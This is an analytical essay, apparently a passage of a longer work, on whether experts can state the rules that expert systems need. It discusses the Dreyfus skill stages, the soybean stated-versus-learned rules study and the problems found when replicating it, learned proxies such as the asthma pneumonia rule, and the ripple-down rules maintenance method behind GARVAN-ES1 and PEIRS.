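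1. A **novice** follows rules about things that anyone can recognize without experience, such as shifting to second gear at a certain speed.
2. An **advanced beginner** also uses signs that people learn only from experience, such as the sound of a straining engine.
3. A **competent** driver has too many facts to consider, so she picks a goal, such as getting there quickly, and concentrates on what matters for it.
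4. A **proficient** driver senses on a wet curve that she is going too fast, then decides whether to brake or ease off the gas.
5. An **expert** eases off without deciding to.

Their argument about expert systems then has five steps:

1. An engineer can encode only rules whose conditions a program can check one by one.
2. People depend on such rules mainly in the early stages of learning.
3. Experts recognize a situation as similar to ones they have met before and respond directly. They do not apply rules, even unconsciously.
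4. An expert who is pressed for her rules will therefore fall back on the ones she learned as a beginner.
5. A program built from those rules can be competent at best, and cannot become an expert.

The brothers tested part of this on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second, and he still more than held his own. The adding presumably left him little attention for working out moves, so he can't have relied much on conscious calculation. But the test does not distinguish a player who uses no rules from one who applies them automatically.

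The third step is the hardest to establish. The Dreyfuses relied heavily on how skilled action feels to the person doing it, but Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give reason to distrust such impressions. Experts can be wrong in thinking that no rule influenced them, just as shoppers can be wrong in thinking that an item's position did not affect their choice. The fourth step has better support, because the clinicians and stockbrokers probably recalled rules from their training.

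Even if the first four steps are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a program need not work the way an expert does. An engineer could build a machine that balances a bicycle using the formula that cyclists don't know. MYCIN's builders did not claim to model how physicians think. *How Expert Should an Expert System Be?* describes CRIB, a program that helped computer engineers find faults. Its knowledge base contained little about the machines' structure or how they worked, but its developers judged it adequate for diagnosis.

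MYCIN's blinded test also counts against the conclusion, since the program did about as well as Stanford's faculty. But the Dreyfuses could fairly object that the faculty had only written summaries and could not use whatever they would have noticed at the bedside, so the test does not settle the matter.

INTERNIST-1's results fit the argument better, since the program did clearly worse than the discussants, who were presumably more expert than the hospital's clinicians. But some of its errors came from simple gaps in its knowledge, such as a finding missing from a disease profile. Someone could state that knowledge and add it, so the program's failures are not good evidence that expertise cannot be captured in rules.

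### The paradox of expertise

Paul Johnson, who studied experts' reasoning at the University of Minnesota, described a "paradox of expertise" in 1983. He argued that people lose awareness of what they know as they master a task, so experts are often least able to describe the knowledge that engineers most want.

Ericsson and Simon had already proposed a mechanism that would produce this effect. They compare practice to compiling a computer program. The compiled version typically runs about ten times faster, but it stores fewer intermediate results and is harder to change. Likewise, a person who has practiced a task enough no longer holds the steps in short-term memory and so can't report them.

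Some of the experiments they review support this. In one, people learned pairs of items that they could connect through a third item from an earlier list, and most of them reported using such connections. A group that practiced for ten extra trials reported using them significantly less often. In another, people solved a long series of anagrams that all scrambled the letters in the same way, but did not report noticing the pattern. They did notice more complicated patterns.

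Practice can therefore leave people unable to report the steps they follow, at least in simple and repetitive tasks. Johnson's claim is broader, and the other evidence supports it less well. Berry and Broadbent's participants stayed about equally good at answering questions as their control improved, which suggests that they gained a skill they could not describe rather than losing a description they once had. Clancey's physicians may never have learned the reasons for their rules. It is also hard to test whether the unreportable knowledge is the most valuable part, because somebody would have to identify it first.

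Experts should be able to report more of their reasoning on unusual cases, where they cannot rely on habit. But Ericsson and Simon also found that people tend to stop talking when a task becomes very demanding. A moderately unusual patient is therefore probably the best choice for an interview, and the interviewer can ask immediately afterward about anything the physician did in silence.

### What better questions can recover

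Researchers have since developed more structured ways of interviewing, often called cognitive task analysis. An interviewer typically takes several experts through the same task and asks at each step what they look for and how they choose what to do next. According to a blog post by the training company MindEdge, Richard Clark and colleagues concluded that experts can't describe 70% of what they do. The post also says George Velmahos and colleagues found that surgeons teaching medical students mostly described their visible actions and left out key parts of their decisions.

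The 70% figure is second-hand here, and any such percentage depends on how researchers count the steps. They usually compare an expert's unprompted account with a fuller one assembled from structured interviews. If the 70% figure was calculated this way, the "missing" steps are ones that experts did describe when asked in the right way. That is good evidence that experts leave out steps, but the method cannot count steps that no expert ever puts into words.

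Omission also explains much of what Clancey found missing from MYCIN. The original rule authors could evidently help him state their strategy and structure once he had a place to record them and knew what to ask. But a better source may be more useful than a better interview for finding the reasons that physicians could not give him.

Even a skilled interviewer may run into other limits. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen, who worked on a medical rule base, came to believe that experts construct explanations to justify a conclusion in a particular context. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that some knowledge belongs to a community rather than to any one member. An engineer can avoid part of the problem by asking experts only for their decisions and having a program infer rules from them.

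## Are rules that experts state worse than rules learned from cases?

The best-known evidence that experts' stated rules are worse comes from a study of soybean diseases. In the 1970s, Ryszard Michalski's group at the University of Illinois made two sets of rules for diagnosing them. The group wrote one set from a plant pathologist's account of how he made diagnoses, and a program inferred the other from plants that pathologists had already diagnosed. *Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules versus Computer Induction from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980) reports that the learned rules did better on a few hundred test cases.

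People usually cite the result as 97.6% accuracy for the learned rules and 71.8% for the rules experts stated. The group's later account, *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983), confirms both figures but also gives a second measure on which the two sets of rules score almost the same.

### Two rule bases for the same plants

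The pathologist was Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in soybean diseases, according to Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*. The researchers described each plant by features that a grower could check in the field, such as the month, recent rainfall and the look of the leaves. The stated rules separated significant signs of a disease from signs that only help confirm it. The rule for powdery mildew has three significant signs (it is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface) and two confirmatory ones (rainfall is below normal, and the temperature is normal or higher).

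A plant's score for a disease is

0.8 × (share of significant signs present) + 0.2 × (share of confirmatory signs present)

Suppose a plant has all three significant signs of powdery mildew in a month with normal rainfall and temperature. Its score for powdery mildew is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The program names the disease with the highest score, if that score is above 0.65, and lists any disease that scores within 0.2 of it as an alternative. In the group's example, the same plant scores 0.79 for downy mildew, even though that disease grows on the underside of the leaf, so the program lists downy mildew as an alternative.

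The researchers chose the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 themselves and found the cutoff of 0.65 by experiment, so much of the "expert's rules" did not come from an expert. A poor score could be due to the pathologist's account of the disease or to the arithmetic the researchers added to it.

For the learned rules, the researchers gave a program 290 diagnosed plants with 15 diseases. For each disease, the program searched for combinations of conditions that fitted all the plants with that disease and none of the others. The resulting rules can look odd. The learned rule for purple seed stain, as the 1983 account prints it, has two alternative sets of conditions. The first has eight conditions, one of which is that the seeds are purple. The second has only three:

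1. The leaves are normal.
2. The seeds are abnormal.
3. The seeds are of normal size.

A plant can therefore match the rule for purple seed stain without having purple seeds. The rule presumably worked because no other disease in the training cases met its three conditions. Those conditions are a proxy, so a grower whose plants had a different seed disease, absent from the training cases, could get a confident wrong answer.

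### A problem of ranking

The group tested both rule bases on 340 other plants.

| Result on 340 plants | Stated rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis first or among the alternatives | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis given | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses per plant | 2.9 | 2.64 |

The stated rules nearly always included the right disease in a list of about three, but in roughly a quarter of cases they ranked another disease first. So the pathologist seems to have described the signs of each disease well enough to narrow 15 possibilities to a few, but his rules were much worse at choosing between diseases that look alike.

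That may be because he described one disease at a time. The learning program had to separate each disease from all the others, and could see from the cases which signs did so. An expert who is asked what powdery mildew looks like has no particular reason to mention what distinguishes it from everything else. (The previous explanations for incomplete reports, such as omitting the obvious, could apply as well.)

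Michie gives different figures. On 376 plants, he reports 83% accuracy for Jacobsen's original rules and more than 99% for the learned rules, which misclassified one plant. His source is a 1976 report, and he counts 19 diseases, so he was describing a larger version of the data. He adds that Jacobsen then worked hard on his rules with the computer's help and got them to 93%, before deciding to use the machine's rules as his own reference material.

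If this is right, feedback from cases closed more than half the gap, which suggests the pathologist could state much of what was missing once he saw where his rules went wrong. But if he was shown his mistakes on the same 376 plants, the 93% figure overestimates how well the revised rules would do on new plants. Michie also had a reason to favor this account, because his laboratory had developed the method behind a commercial program for learning rules from examples, and he was arguing that such programs should replace most interviewing.

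### The data that nobody could find

Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried to check the experiment around 1990. She got the soybean data from a public archive at the University of California, Irvine, and applied the published stated rules by hand. She could not reproduce the published results, even for simple rules.

The data also contained contradictory records. In 144 cases the stem was recorded as normal but also as lodged, or toppled over, which counts as an abnormality. In 39 cases the file gave a color for stem cankers on a plant recorded as having none. Edwards wrote to Michalski, whose group sent her another file. It had 17 cases of each disease, 50 features instead of 35, and no division into training and test cases, so she concluded that it was not the original either.

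Edwards's notes circulated by email in 1991. The following year, Eric Bloedorn of George Mason University forwarded them to the archive as *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992). He wrote in his covering message that the university still had the data from the original paper. Edwards had rejected the file the group sent her, so it is unclear which file he meant.

Edwards compared the two files and found a likely cause for most of the impossible stems. The public file listed the options for lodging as "yes, no", while other features, and the second file, listed absence first. Somebody had probably entered the codes in one order and read them in the other. Swapping the values removed 144 contradictions and introduced only four new ones.

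Two of the stated rules also clashed with the data on rainfall:

- **Rhizoctonia root rot.** The stated rule asks for below-normal rainfall. All ten cases in the public test data had above-normal rainfall. In the second file, 10 of 17 did, and only one had below-normal rainfall.
- **Phyllosticta leaf spot.** The stated rule asks for normal or higher rainfall, and the learned rule asks for normal or lower. The public file agrees with the learned rule and the second file agrees with the stated one.

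The first looks like a plain error, but the pathologist may not have made it. An engineer or a typist could have caused it by reversing a single "less than" sign. Edwards could not determine which version of the second was right.

These errors could account for only part of the 26-point gap. The test's 340 cases include 10 of each of the two diseases. Even if the stated rules missed all 20 and corrected rules got them all right, first-choice accuracy would rise by less than six points. The faulty rules may also have displaced correct diagnoses of other diseases, but this would have to happen in many cases to explain the rest of the gap.

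Edwards scored the stated rules using her own method and a modified version of the two rules. On average across the 15 diseases, they identified the right disease, alone or with others, in 82.9% of cases, and in 83.0% after she removed the contradictions from the data. The difference from the published 96.9% shows how much the result depends on choices that have nothing to do with the pathologist, though it does not refute that figure, since her scoring method was different.

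Her results also support the idea that ranking was the difficulty. On the public data, the stated rules diagnosed brown spot in every plant with alternaria leaf spot and in every plant with frog eye leaf spot. Those three leaf diseases make up 154 of the 340 test cases, so rules that cannot distinguish them will often put the wrong one first.

The result for the learned rules is better supported. The public data set's documentation on RDocumentation lists a 1988 program by Tan and Eshelman that learned from 290 cases and classified the 340 test cases with 97.1% accuracy. That is within half a point of the original result, on data with known errors. But the task may have been unusually easy for a learning program, since the documentation also lists another 1988 paper that explains why the data set is "highly predictable".

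The learned rules probably beat the stated ones on these plants. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain, and nobody can check it without the original file.

### The same formula with clinicians' numbers

The soybean rule bases differed in form as well as source, because the researchers weighted the stated rules but not the learned ones. An earlier medical study made a cleaner comparison. At Leeds, Tim de Dombal's group had built a program to diagnose acute abdominal pain. It used Bayes' theorem instead of rules, combining how common each disease is with how often patients who have it show each finding.

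In *Computer-assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians*, Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) ran this program on 472 patients, using either frequencies the group had recorded from 600 earlier patients or six clinicians' estimates of those frequencies. With the recorded frequencies, the program diagnosed significantly better than unaided clinicians, but with the estimates it often did worse than they did.

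Only the numbers changed, so they must have caused the difference. A Bayesian program is vulnerable to errors in its numbers because it multiplies the evidence from each finding. If a clinician overstates the evidence for a disease by half on each of ten findings, the combined evidence will be too strong by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. MYCIN's choice of drugs was much less sensitive to its numbers.

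The comparison with unaided clinicians is more telling, because if doctors diagnose better than a program that uses doctors' own estimates, they must know something the estimates leave out. The soybean result is similar. The correct answers in that test were plant pathologists' diagnoses, but the first choice given by a plant pathologist's stated rules differed from them in more than a quarter of cases. In both studies, experts were better at judging cases than at supplying the knowledge a program needed to judge them.

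The Leeds study did not collect rules from clinicians, so it does not show that their rules are bad. A doctor may have a sound rule for when to suspect appendicitis without knowing what percentage of appendicitis patients have lost their appetite.

### An expert system that held its own

Other comparisons have found a smaller difference. Ben-David and Frank, in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems*, studied a working expert system that graded applicants for consumer loans at a large Israeli financial institution. Their data covered 390 applications, with the system's grade and the "correct output" for each. They trained 36 standard learning methods on this data, without adjusting any settings, and tested each on applications it had not been trained on.

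The expert system gave the correct grade, out of ten possible grades, in 43.3% of cases. The best learned model was correct in 48.7%, and always choosing the most common grade would have been correct in 29.2%. Twenty of the learned models scored above the expert system, but none by a statistically significant margin. The expert system rose to third place on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

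When Ben-David and Frank treated the grades as numbers and measured how far off each prediction was, the learned models did better. The expert system's average error was 0.090, compared with 0.072 for the best model, and seven models did significantly better than the expert system. Ben-David and Frank give more weight to the first test, because the grades are really a ranking from worse to better, and even a good credit officer cannot tell 0.82 from 0.83.

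The point about false precision is fair, but the first test ignores the order of the grades. It counts a grade that is one step off as no better than one that is nine steps off, and a lender would presumably care about the difference. Together, the two results suggest that the learned models were about as good at predicting the exact grade and somewhat better at avoiding large mistakes. With 390 cases, the first test could also have missed a real difference of a few points.

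Several of the learned models that scored above the expert system used only one fact about the applicant. The simplest of them scored 47.7%. The expert system had taken a couple of person-years to build, while Ben-David and Frank produced all their models in a few days.

The institution still had reasons to start with an expert system rather than a learning program. It had no suitable data at the start, because the 390 cases accumulated while the developers were building and testing the expert system. The experts also trusted rules they had written more than a model they felt they could not control.

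Ben-David and Frank review four earlier comparisons. Besides the soybean study, they list two in which learning did better, one against an expert system at the US Census Bureau and one in checking the quality of laboratory data. But they also write that Mark Musen reported in 1989 that a medical expert system had an advantage over traditional statistical methods. They give no numbers for this fourth comparison, and Musen's article, *Automated support for building and extending expert models*, seems from its title to be mainly about tools for building such systems, so it is weak evidence.

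Few comparisons have been published, and they are probably not a fair sample. Ben-David and Frank point out that companies keep good systems secret, failures are rarely published, and hardly anyone pays to build both kinds of system for the same job.

### Which answers count as correct

These studies do not separate whether a program agrees with the experts' answers from whether it succeeds at the task, such as helping a farmer treat the right disease or a bank get its money back.

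According to the 1983 account, the training cases in the soybean experiment were plants "diagnosed by plant pathologists". Michie describes the diagnoses as confirmed, which may mean that somebody checked them in a laboratory. If nobody did, a learned rule that matches 97.6% of them has reproduced the pathologists' habits, including any mistake they make consistently. Ben-David and Frank never explain where their "correct output" came from, but it was a grade on a ten-step scale, which sounds more like a credit officer's opinion than a record of who repaid.

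Michie describes a student project at Illinois that compared learning from an expert's predictions with learning from actual outcomes. Helmut Braun wanted a program that predicted whether the Dow Jones index would rise, fall or stay put over the next two weeks. With the cooperation of a company that sold such forecasts, he tried training the program on several years of the forecaster's predictions and, separately, on what the index had actually done. Michie expected the second approach to give better predictions, but does not report whether it did.

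Where researchers have checked learned rules against facts instead of opinions, the results are much less impressive than 97.6%. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) used patient records from a cancer institute in Ljubljana. In each of four runs, their program learned from 70% of the patients in each data set and was tested on the rest. The ranges in the table cover three versions of the rules, from the complete rules down to the single most typical combination of conditions for each answer.

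| Task | Patients | Learned rules | Specialists | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from lymph node images | 148 | 80–82% | 85% (an estimate) | Unverified diagnoses |
| Will breast cancer return? | 286 | 60–68% | 64% | The patient's condition five years after surgery |
| Where did the cancer start? | 339 | 29–41% | 42% | The known site of the tumor |

The paper repeats the claim that experts are better at giving examples than at stating rules. Its experiments do not test this, because they compare learned rules with the specialists, not with rules the specialists had stated. The learned rules roughly matched the specialists on two tasks with real answers, both of which were hard for everybody.

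The breast cancer result is weaker than it looks, because percent correct is a poor measure of success when one kind of mistake matters much more than another. In the public version of this data set, 201 of the 286 patients had no recurrence. A program that predicted no recurrence for every patient would be right 70% of the time, which is better than the specialists and all three versions of the rules. But it would be useless, since it would never identify a patient who needed closer watching.

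The same data show that learned rules can capture coincidences. The full rules for recurrence had 41 combinations of conditions and were 60% accurate. When the researchers kept only two of the combinations, accuracy rose to 68%, presumably because most of the others described quirks of the patients in the training set. On the tumor task, though, cutting the rules down that far reduced accuracy from 39% to 29%.

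### Asthma as a good sign

Training on real outcomes does not get rid of proxies either. In the 1990s, Gregory Cooper, Rich Caruana and other researchers compared learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. They had records showing which of about 14,000 patients had died, so the outcomes used for training did not depend on anyone's opinion.

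*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The data did show this pattern. Patients with a history of asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

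The rule that asthmatic patients were low-risk was correct for patients treated in the usual way, but using it to guide treatment could kill people. A hospital that followed it would send them home, taking away the intensive care that had made them low-risk. The records contained outcomes under the doctors' existing decisions, so even perfect accuracy on those records would not have shown what would happen if the hospital decided differently.

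The most accurate method in the comparison was a neural network, which learns a large set of numerical weights that people cannot easily read. It scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The researchers decided against using the network on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they knew about the asthma pattern only because it appeared as a rule in another method's output, and they had no way to tell what similar patterns the network had learned.

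Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that was nearly as flexible but showed the effect of each fact separately. It learned the same pattern for asthma, but a doctor could see the pattern on a graph and remove it.

A doctor recognizes the asthma rule as dangerous because she knows things that were not in the data, namely that asthma affects the lungs and that the hospital treats patients with asthma differently. Asked for a rule, she would probably have said that asthma makes pneumonia more serious. Her rule would have fitted the recorded deaths worse than the learned rule did, but it would have been much safer for deciding whom to send home.

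## Why did approved rules keep needing correction?

A doctor can immediately reject the rule that asthma patients are low-risk and explain what is wrong with it. This may be much easier than writing a rule that never needs correcting. In the 1980s, a group in Sydney spent years repairing the rules of an expert system called GARVAN-ES1 and concluded that they should ask experts to correct particular mistakes instead of asking for general rules.

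### A rule base that was never finished

GARVAN-ES1 interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research, adding comments to laboratory reports to help general practitioners manage their patients. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) reports that it was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, and that its developers maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* (Gaines and Compton) reports that it produced about 6,000 interpretations a year and grew to some 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses.

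The rules began as simple, separate pieces of knowledge, but years of repairs made them complicated and confusing. Menzies (1996), in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, writes that there was always one more major insight to add or one more major error to fix. This happened even though the laboratory equipment whose results the program interpreted did not change during its lifetime. (Other large rule bases, such as XCON, which configured computers, were also hard to maintain.)

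Approved rules kept needing correction partly because rules interact. In a conventional rule base, one rule's conclusion can be another rule's condition, so a small change can affect cases that nobody had in mind. Jan Aikins worried about this when she wondered what a doctor in Boston might do to MYCIN's meningitis rules. The meaning of a term can also drift, as happened with "significant" in MYCIN. GARVAN-ES1's developers could add only about two rules a day.

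### Reasons that depend on the question

Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, traced the maintenance problems to how the group had used experts' answers. They argue that experts justify a decision but never report how they reached it. The justification varies with the situation in which someone asks for it. It is accurate and adequate in that situation, but causes trouble when an engineer turns it into a general rule.

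For example, suppose a pathologist says that a patient has an underactive thyroid. If a colleague thinks the thyroid is normal, the pathologist may answer that the patient has a high level of TSH, the hormone that makes the thyroid work harder. If the colleague instead suspects the effects of another illness, the pathologist needs a reason that distinguishes that illness from an underactive thyroid. Both answers may be good, but an engineer who writes "if TSH is high, the thyroid is underactive" has recorded the first answer without the alternative it was meant to rule out. The program will then apply the rule to patients for whom the pathologist would have considered a different alternative, such as the effects of another illness.

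The same problem may explain why the soybean pathologist's rules were poor at choosing between diseases that look alike.

Compton and Jansen's claim differs from Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people are often wrong about what influenced them. A pathologist's justification can be medically correct even if something else led her to the diagnosis. Compton and Jansen's "never" is probably too strong, since Ericsson and Simon showed that people can report some of their thinking while they work. But engineers usually asked experts for reasons rather than having them think aloud, so the weaker claim that most rules came from justifications is plausible.

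Menzies collects other evidence that experts' statements depend on their context. In a study by Shaw, geologists built knowledge bases for the same field and reviewed them twelve weeks later. One geologist understood three-fifths of her own knowledge base and 31.2% of a colleague's, and agreed with 8.3% of the colleague's. These were presumably among the worst results, but they suggest that an expert's approval of a set of rules may not last three months. Menzies also repeats a story about an expert who could not solve a problem over the phone but solved it instantly on walking into the room.

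### Correcting a rule only where it failed

The group's remedy was ripple-down rules, a method in which an expert corrects a rule base by adding exceptions one case at a time. Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992) present it in *Ripple down rules* as a way of turning knowledge acquisition into maintenance. Richards explains that the method follows what experts at the Garvan Institute already did, which was to look at a case, make a recommendation and, if asked, point to features of the case that supported it.

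The rule base starts with a single default rule, which for thyroid tests concludes that the patient has no thyroid disorder. It then grows as follows:

1. The program runs a patient's results through the rules. Whenever the patient meets a rule's conditions, the program checks whether any exception to that rule also applies. It reports the conclusion of the last rule whose conditions the patient met.
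2. The expert reads the conclusion. If she accepts it, the rules stay as they are.
3. If she rejects it, she enters the correct conclusion. The program shows her how this patient differs from the one who prompted the faulty rule, which is that rule's "cornerstone case".
4. She picks one or more of the differences as conditions for a new rule.
5. The program attaches the new rule to the faulty one as an exception, and stores the new patient as its cornerstone case. It will test the exception only on later patients who reach the same point.

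The expert leaves the old rule unchanged, so a correction can affect only patients who would otherwise have received the conclusion she rejected.

### Three thyroid patients

Gaines and Compton give an example from a version of GARVAN-ES1 that the group rebuilt with ripple-down rules. It includes three women with low results on T3 and FTI, two measures of thyroid hormone. The example identifies diagnoses only by number.

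| | Case 2 | Case 25 | Case 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | low | low | low |
| FTI | low | low | low |
| TSH | normal | high | high |
| Sick | yes | no | yes |
| Ovulatory | no | yes | no |
| Correct diagnosis | 32 | 11 | 15 |

Case 2 is the cornerstone case for a rule that gives diagnosis 32 when T3 and FTI are both low. Case 25 also meets those conditions, but the correct diagnosis is 11. TSH is high in case 25 but normal in case 2, so the rule has an exception that gives diagnosis 11 when TSH is high.

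The patient in case 41 meets the conditions of both the rule and its exception, so the program gives her diagnosis 11. The expert says it should be 15. She differs from the patient in case 25 in three relevant ways: she is sick, she is not ovulatory, and her TSH has an additional "borderline" entry. The expert could have used all three differences but picked only the first, so the new exception gives diagnosis 15 if the patient is sick.

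The original rule had two conditions and one conclusion. After both corrections, it would take three ordinary rules to express the same knowledge:

- If T3 and FTI are low and TSH is not high, the diagnosis is 32.
- If T3 and FTI are low, TSH is high and the patient is not sick, the diagnosis is 11.
- If T3 and FTI are low, TSH is high and the patient is sick, the diagnosis is 15.

The exceptions make little sense on their own. "If the patient is sick, the diagnosis is 15" would be wrong even for the patient in case 2, who was sick and had diagnosis 32. The exception works because the program tests it only on patients with low T3, low FTI and high TSH, who would otherwise get diagnosis 11. The expert gave sickness as a reason for choosing 15 over 11.

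But the exception is based on a comparison between two women. Being sick may be the medical reason for the different diagnosis, or it may just happen to be true of one woman and not the other. An expert's medical knowledge should help her pick the difference that matters. She can also add a feature that nobody had recorded. Gaines and Compton point out that a program learning from a fixed set of features can't do this. Still, the condition she picks can be a proxy, and a later patient may require an exception to the exception.

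A new rule can also change diagnoses that were correct. Suppose several sick patients had correctly received diagnosis 11 before case 41. The expert compares case 41 only with case 25, so her new rule will change the diagnosis for any similar patient who returns. Compton, Preston and colleagues acknowledge this risk in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* and report that Brian Gaines suggested storing every case and checking each new rule against all of them.

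### Results in the laboratory

Gaines and Compton report that the rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 had about 550 simpler rules, and that the group went from adding about two rules a day to ten an hour. This is a large improvement, but the comparison favors the new method because the group had already worked on the same diagnoses for years and knew many of the distinctions the rules had to make.

PEIRS was a stronger test. It interpreted chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney and was the first ripple-down system in routine use. *Peirs* (Edwards, Malor and colleagues, 1993) describes it as maintained by its users. Pathologists built it without a knowledge engineer while the laboratory was using it. Its average rule had only one or two conditions. Menzies reports that maintaining a system of 2,000 rules took a few minutes a day, and that PEIRS covered 20% of human biochemistry with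 99% accuracy.

The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because Menzies does not explain how the developers measured it. Richards notes that the most common conclusion in pathology is that nothing is abnormal, so a program that always gave this conclusion would be right about many patients. The figure also does not measure whether the comments changed how doctors treated patients.

Laboratories continued to use the method. *Ripple Down Rules*, a University of New South Wales web page, summarizes a 2006 article about one pathology laboratory that had built over 16,000 rules. Its pathologists added them as a minor extension of their normal work. The page misprints the number of patient reports the laboratory had processed as "6,000,00", so the total was at least 600,000 and probably more than six million. The pathologists kept adding rules, which is fairly good evidence that they found the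 system worth having, but not that the rules were nearly complete. PEIRS's sponsors did not expect theirs to be. They added a permanent maintenance item to their budget and planned for an expert to review the program's diagnoses and change some of its rules every day.

Keeping each correction local also leads to repetition. If being sick matters for patients with several combinations of test results, an expert may have to enter the same condition as an exception in several places. The simplest form of the method has a related problem because it gives each case only one conclusion. In Richards's example, a rule base identifies five animals. If the expert later wants the program to say whether each animal is a mammal or an amphibian, she has to override every rule, and five rules become ten. A later version that allows several conclusions per case needs eight rules, because one rule can cover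 all the amphibians.

The repetition may be less serious than it sounds. Compton and colleagues cite simulations in which rule bases built from corrections were at least as compact and accurate as those that programs learned from cases. But an expert who discovers that a repeated condition is medically wrong may still have to correct it everywhere it appears.

### Warning that a case is unfamiliar

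Ripple-down rules improve only when someone notices a mistake. If a pathologist overlooks one, the rule will repeat it for the next similar patient. Checking every report takes time, and people may check less carefully when nearly all the reports are right.

Experts cannot practically supply every exception in advance. Compton and colleagues used thyroid records with 32 features, which would allow more than four billion combinations even if each feature had only two possible values. Most of those combinations would never occur, and experts' answers about combinations they have never seen are speculative.

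Compton and colleagues had the program warn the expert when a case looked unfamiliar. For each path through the rules, the program stores the values each feature has had in earlier cases, or the highest and lowest values if the feature is a number. If a new case has a value outside that record, the program prompts the expert to check its conclusion. If she accepts the conclusion, the program adds the value to its record, and if she rejects it, she writes an exception.

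A perhaps apocryphal program diagnoses a man as pregnant from his laboratory results because it lacks the fact that only women become pregnant. Lenat would have added that fact. A method that warns when a case differs from earlier cases with the same conclusion could catch the mistake without it, because every earlier patient diagnosed as pregnant by the same rules would have been female. The program could not identify the error itself, but it could refer the case to a person who could.

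In an earlier trial, a human expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system with these warnings. The program warned about every error it made, but also gave needless warnings on about 40% of cases. For a larger test, the researchers replaced the human with a simulated expert, a set of rules that another program had learned from the same kind of cases. They started with an empty rule base and counted the warnings as it grew.

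| Test | Cases | Errors that triggered a warning | Errors without a warning, as a share of all cases | Needless warnings, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid, every error corrected | 21,822 | 92% | 0.2% | about 15% |
| Thyroid, only errors with warnings corrected | 21,822 | 86% | 0.4% | about 15% |
| Chess endgames, every error corrected | 3,196 | 81% | 0.3% | 7% |
| Tic-tac-toe, every error corrected | 958 | 72% | 1.5% | 14% |

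The second row is the most realistic test of whether an expert could check only the reports with warnings. The rule base was wrong on 2.8% of cases. The warnings caught most of these errors, but only about one warning in seven was right. An expert would have had to check roughly 17% of the reports instead of all of them, and one report in 250 would have gone out with an undetected mistake.

When the program made a mistake without giving a warning, nobody added the missing rule, so it could make the same mistake again. Compton and colleagues attribute half of the undetected errors in this test to missing rules rather than to the difficulty of the cases.

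In nearly all of the 47 undetected errors from the test in which the simulated expert corrected everything, the patient's results were almost normal. One slightly abnormal result may mean nothing, but several together may point to a disease. The method checks each feature separately, so it gives no warning if every value is within the range of values in earlier cases. Tic-tac-toe was harder still because the meaning of one square depends entirely on the others.

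The warnings also depended on context. The program failed to warn about 8% of the thyroid errors when it stored the values by path, but 52% when it stored them by conclusion. Different paths can lead to the same diagnosis, so a value that is common for the diagnosis overall may be very unusual on one of those paths.

The thyroid test was easier than laboratory work in one respect, because the researchers had consistent conclusions from GARVAN-ES1, an older expert system, to use as the correct answers. The 2.8% therefore measures how often the new rule base disagreed with GARVAN-ES1, not how often it misdiagnosed patients.

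Many needless warnings seem avoidable, since the human expert in the earlier trial said he could dismiss most of them on obvious grounds. For example, high TSH is a sign of an underactive thyroid, so the highest TSH yet seen is no reason to doubt that diagnosis. Compton and colleagues proposed a second rule base to cancel warnings like this, but had not tested it.

That proposal raises what Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, calls the recursive maintenance problem. If developers use one knowledge base to maintain another, they may need a third to maintain the second, and so on. Compton and colleagues thought they could stop at two. If a case was unlike those the second rule base had already handled, the program would restore the original warning and leave the decision to the expert.

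### Was context really the cause?

Menzies worked in the same university department as Compton and preferred methods that keep knowledge easy to change. But in a 1996 article he accepted that the evidence for Compton and Jansen's view of knowledge was not convincing, and that the field's few experiments had poor controls.

He plotted the size of GARVAN-ES1's rule base over time and found that it fitted either a straight line or a logarithmic curve, which rises ever more slowly. He argued that steady growth would support the view that knowledge depends on context, while slowing growth would suggest that the rules were gradually approaching the truth. The group retired the program before it had enough data to tell which fit was right.

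More data might not have settled the matter, because rule bases can keep growing for other reasons. Menzies himself describes a study by Jason Catlett in which a program learned decision trees for eleven problems, using either all the training cases or half of them. Using all the cases always made the trees more accurate, but it reduced error by only 0.97% on average and made the trees 53% larger on average. The trees grew even though no expert was justifying rules to anyone. GARVAN-ES1 may have kept growing partly because unusual patients kept arriving.

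The program's field may also have been less stable than Menzies assumed. For the thyroid test, Compton and colleagues chose cases from a period when the patterns in the data did not appear to be changing. This suggests that the patterns may have changed at other times in the ten years of records, though the program may not have been in use for all of those years.

These explanations are compatible with Compton and Jansen's. An expert may state a rule too broadly because she has a particular alternative in mind, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a rare patient exposes it. Ripple-down rules would help in either case, so their success does not show which cause was more important.

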